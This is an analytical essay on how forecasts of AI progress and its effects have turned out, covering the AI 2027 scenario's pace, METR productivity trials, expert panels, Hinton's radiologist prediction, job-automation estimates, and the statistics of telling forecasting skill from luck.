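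The authors use a *pace multiplier*, which is 1 if events keep to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 if they move half as fast. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, in October, so by this crude measure the pace was about a third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The score on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The authors had expected it to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

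Combining such results into one number requires choosing how to weight them. Seven of the authors' 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Averaging all the predictions equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. If all seven computing power predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight would have to average about 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%.

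They use categories because most of their uncertainty is about what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, which they can observe more directly. This seems sensible, and it gives a less flattering result (60%) than averaging the predictions one by one (84%). Still, they explain the choice alongside the results, and a critic with a different view of what matters could defend 84% almost as easily.

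### Two predictions that are hard to grade

One category was *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. In the scenario it reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. The authors graded uplift as behind pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its early 2025 level. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 is similar to their original assumption for the start of the scenario. The poor grade therefore comes mostly from correcting the starting point, and is little evidence of how fast uplift grew during the year.

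The evidence on how much AI speeds up work was also thin and contradictory. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later Anthropic survey of its technical staff, the median answer was that AI made their coding twice as fast. The two groups worked in different settings with different tools, and Anthropic's staff were estimating their own speed.

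The other difficult case involves the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR measures it on software tasks. The AI Futures Project published a graph of the time horizon it expected at an 80% success rate, but the graph contained an error. Progress in 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as the erroneous graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model that was supposed to produce the graph.

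Either the model or the graph could count as the forecast. The model better reflects what the authors believed, but readers saw the graph, and forecasters who may replace a published line after the fact can excuse a miss in a way that others can't. The authors report both numbers, which is about the best they could do. The AI systems and their measured horizons are the same in both cases, so the two numbers also show how much a verdict can depend on which version is scored.

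The scenario's descriptive claims did better, and the authors judge most of them to be on pace. They had expected companies to advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to attract many users, and they count ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as a match. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate the gap at zero to two months. The authors acknowledge that a few claims were easy because they were already true in April 2025. Other claims were vague. One reader objected that the scenario has companies updating their models "frequently," which could count as correct whether the updates were monthly or daily.

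### From 65% to a new date

The authors then used a rounded pace of 65% to adjust the dates of the scenario's later events. Counting from April 2025 roughly reproduces the calculation. In the original scenario, full automation of coding was due about 21 months after that date, in early 2027, and superintelligence about 33 months after it.

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or July 2029

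This matches their range of late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect companies to add computing power and researchers more slowly in future. Accounting for this with a separate model shifts the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The calculation assumes that an average of progress in revenue, valuations, test scores and computing power in 2025 also applies to the speed of AI research in 2028. That is a strong assumption, particularly in a scenario where AI speeds up its own development. The authors did not rely on the calculation alone. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than the rescaled scenario implied.

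### The 2026 revisions

Over the following months, the authors' estimates moved back towards the original dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of that change came from new time-horizon measurements. Some came from Kokotajlo lowering the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one year after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

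In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly and described "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They added a method based on uplift, but its main input is hard to estimate. A copy of the update on another site gives Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was making coding twice as fast. The evidence for that estimate ranged from a speed-up of 1.04 times, at the low end of METR's results, to an average of four times in an Anthropic staff survey.

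The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone would be speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human research teams before 2029. By November all the authors thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

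AI's effect on research was one of the areas lagging behind the scenario, but it moved ahead of schedule in less than a year. This doesn't mean the whole scenario is ahead, because the November comparison covers only one quantity at one company. Still, the change shows that the early grade was weak evidence about the scenario's most important years.

Other forecasters were caught out as well. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

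Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Cotra, a colleague of the investigators, wanted to see much more concrete evidence.

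The writer Ramez Naam makes a different criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which is that forecasters are tracking the wrong outcome. He uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work, where AI completes much shorter tasks than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of real work tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than either predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier.

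Naam and METR may both be right. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR did its study, and a company's models can improve quickly on tests while its staff still give them fairly short tasks. But AI 2027 is a story about AI doing real research, so Naam's measure is arguably closer to what it forecast than a benchmark score is. If the workplace data hold up, the time-horizon prediction was on pace only in a narrow sense.

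### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, so few have resolved.

The clearest early result is that experts underestimated progress on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. Their median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%, the median they had forecast for the end of 2030. However, a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

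The percentages make the error look more precise than it is, because the hard set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post. The leading models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. Between them, the leading models had already solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that some AI system could solve. The experts were clearly too cautious, but this one question isn't enough to show by how much.

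Forecasts did better on time horizons, at least for the near future. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast, and the other two groups' forecasts allowed for less than half an hour of further growth in the remaining seven months. Some panellists may have answered after METR's announcement, which would make the forecasts look slightly better than they were.

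In its longer-range forecasts, the panel appears to assume a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected the horizon to pass eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027, though that trend may not hold.

By early March 2026, Cotra thought her January forecast for the end of the year was also clearly too low. She had predicted that the longest horizon at a 50% success rate would be 24 hours, when the best model's was just under five hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend since 2019, slightly less than two doublings a year, pointed to somewhat under 20 hours, and that she raised this because progress might have sped up. Three doublings a year would have given about 39 hours. The forecast has not been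 resolved, and she had warned in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

Cotra also predicted, with about 80% confidence in each case, five tasks that AI would manage by the end of 2026 and five that it would not. She expected AI to fail, for example, at writing a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference would publish. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how she decided in the summer, after AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, that this prediction was wrong. When she scored it, she found the answer more ambiguous than she had assumed.

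LEAP panellists have also forecast when AI will beat people at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's February 2026 summary, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment complains that the full report differs greatly from the summary. In July the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Matching here means that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

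*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Neither result means that AI has overtaken people, so the superforecasters' prediction is still unresolved, but 2028 now looks late given how fast the gap has closed.

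### Do the errors run one way?

Forecasts of AI capabilities have had mixed results. Most of those from 2021 and 2022 were too low. Those from the end of 2024 were close on several benchmarks, while AI 2027, from early 2025, mostly predicted faster progress that year than occurred. Several forecasts made between late 2025 and spring 2026 already look too low. The simplest explanation is that progress sped up. If METR is right about Anthropic, a forecaster who accurately extrapolated the trend up to October 2025 would still have predicted too little progress for 2026. The recent misses would then share a cause, so five of them would be much weaker evidence of a general bias towards caution than five unrelated mistakes.

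Comparing groups is harder because they have mostly answered different questions. LEAP's experts were too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro, whereas the AI Futures Project's staff tended to be too optimistic about 2025. Three of the staff still ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 on the AI Digest leaderboard, although each did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress. These three may not be representative, because staff could choose whether to be named, and Lifland, who decided how the questions were resolved and scored, stayed anonymous.

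Whether forecasts turn out too high or too low seems to depend on the type of question. The AI Digest survey and Cotra's forecasts both underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. On benchmarks, people have tended to underestimate progress when scores start near zero, as with MATH, LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath before o3. On SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already above 70% by the time many people answered the survey, both the survey and AI 2027 predicted scores that were too high. Scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top, and forecasters may be failing to anticipate both the speed-up and the slowdown. But this pattern is based on only a handful of benchmarks and was noticed after the results came in.

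Applying the same correction to every forecast would not have helped much, because some were too high and others too low. In the AI Digest survey, the actual rise was 78% of what the median respondent expected on SWE-bench Verified and 174% on Cybench.

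## How have forecasts of AI's effects on work, the economy and safety turned out?

A benchmark usually produces a score within days of a model's release. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, output or safety take much longer to check, and the most famous ones are remarks with no stated rules for judging them. Revenue forecasts are an exception, because they can be checked almost as clearly as forecasts of test scores. The median revenue forecast in AI Digest's survey was only about half the actual figure. For most other effects, someone first has to work out what the forecaster was committed to.

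### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. A medical resident writing in The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added it might take ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, writes that Hinton also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

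The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but whether training should stop also depended on hospitals, insurers and the demand for scans. His comparison of radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff also suggested that their jobs would disappear, which is what most people remember. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

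His ten years end in 2026, and his claim about jobs was clearly wrong. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, says the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives a rise of 12% from 2010 to 2022, while figures in AJMC, a managed-care journal, imply a rise of 30% from 2016 to 2023. Radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and one recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions in May 2026.

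Hinton's prediction about reading scans came much closer, though whether it was right depends on the test. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Hinton was therefore right about that narrow task within about a year, but his prediction still didn't hold for a broad set of difficult cases in late 2025. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested doctors and five general-purpose AI models on 50 such cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

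The gap looks much smaller in the second version of the test, which has 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, diagnosed almost as many cases correctly as the radiologists did. But the main score also deducts points for confident mistakes, and on that measure the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. So for general diagnosis, Hinton's five-year date was wrong and his ten-year date looks only narrowly wrong, though his forecast for radiologists' jobs was completely wrong.

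### What kept radiologists employed

One explanation is that the tests overstated the software's accuracy. According to Works in Progress, accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from a hospital it was not trained on. Of the models in 2024 whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Most models also detect only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work.

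Law and insurance also make it harder to replace radiologists with AI. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that no doctor has checked. Some people think these rules are now the main obstacle. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals, who believes AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", and then argues against him. If the hospital head is right, part of Hinton's error was misjudging regulation.

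Herpfer stresses a different explanation, that radiologists do much more than read scans. They also consult other doctors, supervise examinations and sometimes carry out procedures, and he argues that automating one task leaves more time for the others. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

Radiologists needed for the same number of scans = 100 × (1 − 0.36) = 64

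Growth in scans needed to employ all 100 = 1 ÷ 0.64 − 1 ≈ 56%

Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have supported only 80 of the original 100 radiologists. A reader of the *Works in Progress* article objected that the 36% figure is too low for a typical radiologist, because the total working time includes meals and hands-on procedures that many never perform. At 60%, the number of scans would have to rise by 150% to keep all 100 employed. A varied job may therefore survive automation while employing far fewer people. The number of radiologists hasn't fallen, partly because software hasn't yet taken over most of the reading.

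Demand can grow that much, though. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Vancouver hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Nobody lost their job. Scans per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, as doctors ordered scans they would not have bothered with before.

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually easy to automate, so the survival of their jobs should make us more confident about other jobs. This is reasonable up to a point, but radiologists had legal protection that many workers lack. No law requires a licensed professional to make the final decision on a social media post, and machines already make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

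### The 47% of jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk. Many people read this as a forecast for a specific period. New Statesman described it as a prediction about the 2030s, while *Behind the headline number*, a critique of the study, gives the period as the next 10 to 20 years.

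In Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*, Frey replies that the study "wasn't even a prediction". It estimated which jobs could technically be automated "over some unspecified number of years", and did not estimate how many employers would automate them. Readers had some reason to treat it as a forecast, because the original paper also suggests that the period might be a decade or two. But even with a date, an estimate of which jobs could be automated is not a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne could be right that machines were able to do these jobs even if 47% of Americans were still doing them in 2033.

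This makes the headline number almost impossible to score. The OECD describes another approach that put only 10% of US jobs at high risk in 2012, and employment statistics can't show which figure is correct. *Behind the headline number* criticises the headline estimate's method, especially the subjective decision about which occupations counted as fully automatable.

The ranking of jobs by risk is easier to test, because employment should grow more slowly in jobs at higher risk. Georgieff and Milanez checked this for 38 occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using risk estimates from 2012. Total employment grew in every country, and countries with more jobs at risk did no worse than the others. But the OECD reports that within countries, employment grew by only 6% in high-risk jobs, compared with 18% in low-risk ones.

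By the end of the period, there were therefore about 10% fewer high-risk jobs than if they had grown as fast as low-risk jobs (106 ÷ 118 ≈ 0.90). That fits the view that automation was holding them back. But high-risk jobs also employed more people with little education, whose numbers were falling. Trade and changes in what people buy could have had the same effect. To score a forecast about automation, we need to know how much of the 10% automation caused.

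The same problem applies to any forecast of AI's effect on employment. Suppose someone predicts that AI will leave 10% fewer translators in 2030 than there would otherwise have been. If the number would have grown from 100 to 120 without AI, the forecast would be correct if employment rose by 8%, to 108. But if a recession cut the number from 100 to 90 and AI had no effect, the 10% fall in employment would make a wrong forecast look correct.

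A headcount is enough to check some claims. Hinton implied that radiologists would nearly vanish, but their number grew. We can't tell from the headcount whether AI raised or lowered that number by a few per cent.

### A trial with experienced programmers

A randomised trial can measure what AI caused, and METR ran one in early 2025 that also collected forecasts. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI use. They also gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the study and asked them to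 predict the result.

| | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

All three groups got the direction wrong. Everyone knew what the researchers would measure, so vague wording can't explain the error. The experts could also earn up to $50, and in some cases $100, for an accurate answer. The researchers acknowledge that the payment formula was not quite a proper scoring rule, but that could hardly explain an error of nearly 60 percentage points.

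The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took (about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). But they were wrong about how AI would affect their work, and they didn't notice the error while doing it. This is a strong reason for caution about any study that relies on asking people how much AI helps them.

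The result covers a narrow setting, since the programmers knew their projects very well and had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Becker and colleagues think AI could easily speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The 19% slowdown is also uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and other programmers declined to take part. The missing tasks and people were probably those for which AI helped most, so the true speed-up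 was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

The forecast of 24% less time was wrong for early 2025, but it is well within the later interval for the returning programmers. The forecasters may have been too early, as with Hinton's claim about reading scans. This is now harder to test because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

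Surveys avoid that problem, but they record only people's own estimates. In another METR survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR (2026) gives some tentative reasons to doubt numbers this large. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Repeating the survey in 2027 would show only whether people still believe AI helps this much, and the programmers in the first trial were wrong when they believed AI was helping them.

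### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. The prediction has a number and a deadline, September 2025, so it looks much easier to check than Hinton's remark. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor dismisses the number of lines as a measure and grades the prediction as false "in the relevant sense", but doesn't explain which sense she means.

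Amodei's forecast doesn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. METR's February 2026 update mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That figure excludes other companies' tools and AI-written code that people submitted under their own names, so the full share must have been higher, but it would have to be more than 20 times the 4% figure to reach 90%. Counting lines inside an AI company, where engineers use the newest agents all day, would give a far larger share, perhaps close to 90% by 2026. The forecast was therefore wrong about the world's code by September 2025, though it may only have been late for the most enthusiastic users.

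The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much time it saves. In METR's first trial, programmers produced 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, but took 19% longer to finish. Even if AI instantly did 90% of the code writing for a programmer who spends 30% of the week on it, that would save only 27% of the week.

Time still needed = 1 − (0.30 × 0.90) = 0.73

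The programmer finishes in 73% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.4, and checking the AI's work would reduce that speed-up. Having AI write "90% of the code" would therefore increase output by far less than tenfold.

Counting the effort that AI replaces has a different flaw, because it can include work that people wouldn't have done by hand. Epoch AI has estimated how long the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would have taken to write without AI. It warns that the time saved overstates the gain in productivity because it includes such code.

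### Growth and unemployment

Forecasts for the whole economy usually look about ten years ahead, so it is too early to check their main numbers. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs projected that generative AI could raise global GDP by about 7% over ten years and add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu forecast a much smaller effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimating that AI would raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

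Neither final number can be checked by late 2026. The US productivity projection may be hard to check even after that, because its ten years begin after "widespread adoption", and nobody has specified when that is. The effect Acemoglu predicts works out at less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than a point from one year to the next, so an effect that small would not show up in the national figures even if he were exactly right.

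His inputs are easier to check. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average saving on those tasks.

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Trials like METR's are evidence about how much AI saves on each task, though each trial covers only one kind of work, and surveys of businesses are evidence about the share of tasks AI affects. If AI affected 20% of tasks rather than 4.6%, with the same saving on each, the gain would be about 2.9%. Good data on where companies use AI profitably could therefore strengthen or weaken Acemoglu's estimate before 2034.

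Forecasts about jobs are harder to break down this way. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, although he has more recently argued that it may also change and expand some kinds of work. The five years have not passed, and it is unclear from the warning whether a job counts as eliminated if the company would have cut it anyway. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. Such statements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, since a company may prefer to blame new technology over falling sales or earlier overhiring.

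Taylor's collection includes a more precise forecast from Guive Assadi, who gave less than a 30% chance that US unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the following five years. That forecast will be easy to check, but it doesn't isolate AI's effect, since a banking crisis alone could push unemployment above 10%. Likewise, changes in immigration or retirement could decide whether US employment in 2035 is closer to the Metaculus forecast or the official one.

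Extreme predictions can be graded with less care. One commentator in Taylor's list predicted in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, which was false under any sensible definition. Taylor finds that most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded were too bold. But she chose them for convenience, and people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so we can't use her list to judge forecasters in general.

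### When nothing bad happens

Many safety forecasts are also hard to check because they concern dangers rather than events. In 2025, the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that AI would probably become capable that year of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor grades this forecast "likely false" because there is no strong sign that it came true.

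That may be right, but the absence of a disaster is poor evidence for it, since Brundage predicted only that AI would become capable of causing one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such capabilities exist and, if they do, a 5% chance each year that someone uses them to cause a serious incident.

Probability after a year with no incident = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

A year without an incident barely changes the estimate. It would take about 14 such years to bring the probability below one in three. For rare harms, directly testing what AI enables people to do is much more informative than waiting to see whether they occur.

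OpenAI's CBRN rating had counted against the AI Digest respondents who doubted that models would help novices much. But a randomised biology laboratory trial reported in 2026 seems to support them. It had 153 participants and found no significant difference on its main endpoint between novices who had AI help and those who didn't.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. A company can rate a model as dangerous as a precaution, before anyone has shown that it helps in practice. A model may also answer written questions about laboratory work very well while a beginner using it still spoils the experiment. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic improvement for novices using AI from mid-2025, but a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest effect, and the trial doesn't tell us much about the models of late 2026.

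### Why effects are harder to check than test scores

Sarma and colleagues divide the path to AI's effects into capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Benchmarks measure only capability, and the later stages can take decades. In 1998 the US approved computer programs that help doctors find breast cancer on mammograms, after trials in which doctors using them did better than doctors alone. Medicare began to pay extra for their use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors used them on about 74% of mammograms, so a forecast of rapid adoption would have been right.

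A prediction that the software would improve care would have been wrong. Researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics using it did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra for its use in 2018, twenty years after approval. For much of that period, the adoption figures were a misleading guide to whether the software helped patients.

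AI's effects also have no single agreed measure. A benchmark's owners decide what counts as a correct answer, but nobody can settle what counts as "writing the code" or "replacing a job". Even the number of radiologists varies by source. Choosing a measure in advance prevents arguments later, but the measure with the best data may be the wrong one. This was true of the number of mammograms read with software.

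For nearly all of these forecasts, it is hard to tell what AI caused, because we never see the same year without it. For example, some people warned that deepfakes would sway the 2024 elections. Neither the number of fake videos nor a candidate's defeat shows how many votes the videos changed. Comparing people who saw a fake with people who didn't would help only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

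Data are also scarce. Researchers can run 16 models on 200 scans and repeat the test next month, but they can't rerun 2026 in the US labour market. Trials can create more comparisons, but they are slow and expensive, and fixing one weakness can make another worse. METR has considered having each programmer do all their tasks either with or without AI, instead of assigning each task separately. Programmers could then no longer hold back their favourite tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

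## How much can a limited number of outcomes tell us about a forecaster?

A forecast about AI that resolves unambiguously adds only one outcome to what is usually a short record. In a record that short, luck can easily matter more than skill. Simple arithmetic shows how many questions it takes to tell skill from luck.

### How long luck lasts

Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster always says 70% and a weaker one always says 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when an event happens (0.09 against 0.16) and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't (0.49 against 0.36).

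Average advantage per question = 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

Standard deviation per question = 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.0917

On a single question, luck typically affects the gap between two forecasters' scores about nine times as much as skill does. Averaging the gap over n independent questions divides its standard deviation by √n. The better forecaster has a 95% chance of finishing ahead once their expected advantage per question equals 1.645 standard deviations of that average.

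Questions needed = (1.645 × 0.0917 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 227

With the logarithmic score, it takes about 240 questions to tell the two forecasters apart. After only ten questions, the weaker forecaster would still be ahead 35% of the time. The number of questions needed falls quickly as the weaker forecaster gets worse.

| Weaker forecaster always says | Questions needed (Brier score) |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 910 |
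| 60% | about 230 |
| 50% | about 57 |
| 40% | about 25 |

These are best cases because one of the two forecasters knows the true chance. If the true chance were 66%, the forecaster who said 70% would still be closer, but we would need about 6,000 questions for the same 95% chance of ranking the two correctly.

*The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. By the arithmetic above, 100 questions are enough if the weaker forecaster is off by about 15 percentage points, which is a large gap.

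MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football forecasting contest in the mathematics department at York. If two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 points, a gap of 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions would be hard to explain by luck. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup contest, over 64 matches, by 0.002. The runner-up was the head of department, who submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that the win was probably luck.

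The more people enter a forecasting contest, the more likely it is that one of them gets very lucky. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 people whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate person, and the best forecasters never won. They gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same scores, while some of the many less accurate people happened to err in the right direction and beat them.

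The simulation exaggerates the problem, as Aldous partly acknowledges. It assumes that people's errors are unrelated, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. When Aldous assumed that nobody came close to the true probabilities, better forecasters won more often. Still, AI Digest's leaderboard ranked 413 people on far fewer than 100 questions, so finishing third or tenth is only weak evidence of skill.

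*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, found that a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average would beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests. A reader suggested that if 100 questions can't show which of two forecasters is better, perhaps the difference doesn't matter. That is often reasonable, since few decisions depend on whether a probability is 60% or 70%. It is much less reasonable for rare disasters, where 1% and one in a million call for completely different policies.

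### Questions that share a cause

All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and AI questions rarely are. A year of unusually fast progress can raise benchmark scores, revenue and risk ratings together. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r, then n questions give as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

Effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

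The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk has 38 resolved questions. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.2.

38 ÷ (1 + 37 × 0.2) = 38 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 4.5

With a correlation of 0.2, 38 questions would provide about as much information as four or five independent ones. Adding more of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed five. Of the forecasters who say 70% and 60%, the better one would finish ahead about 75% of the time on 38 independent questions, but only about 60% of the time on 38 correlated ones.

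The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With a correlation of 0.05, the 38 questions count as about 13 independent questions, and with 0.5 they count as two.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. To compare two forecasters, we need to know how the gap between their scores on each question correlates across questions, which can differ from the correlation between the events. If one person gives higher probabilities than the other on every question, a fast year helps that person on all of them. But if that person is higher on half the questions and lower by similar amounts on the rest, a fast year helps on some and hurts on others, and most of the dependence cancels out.

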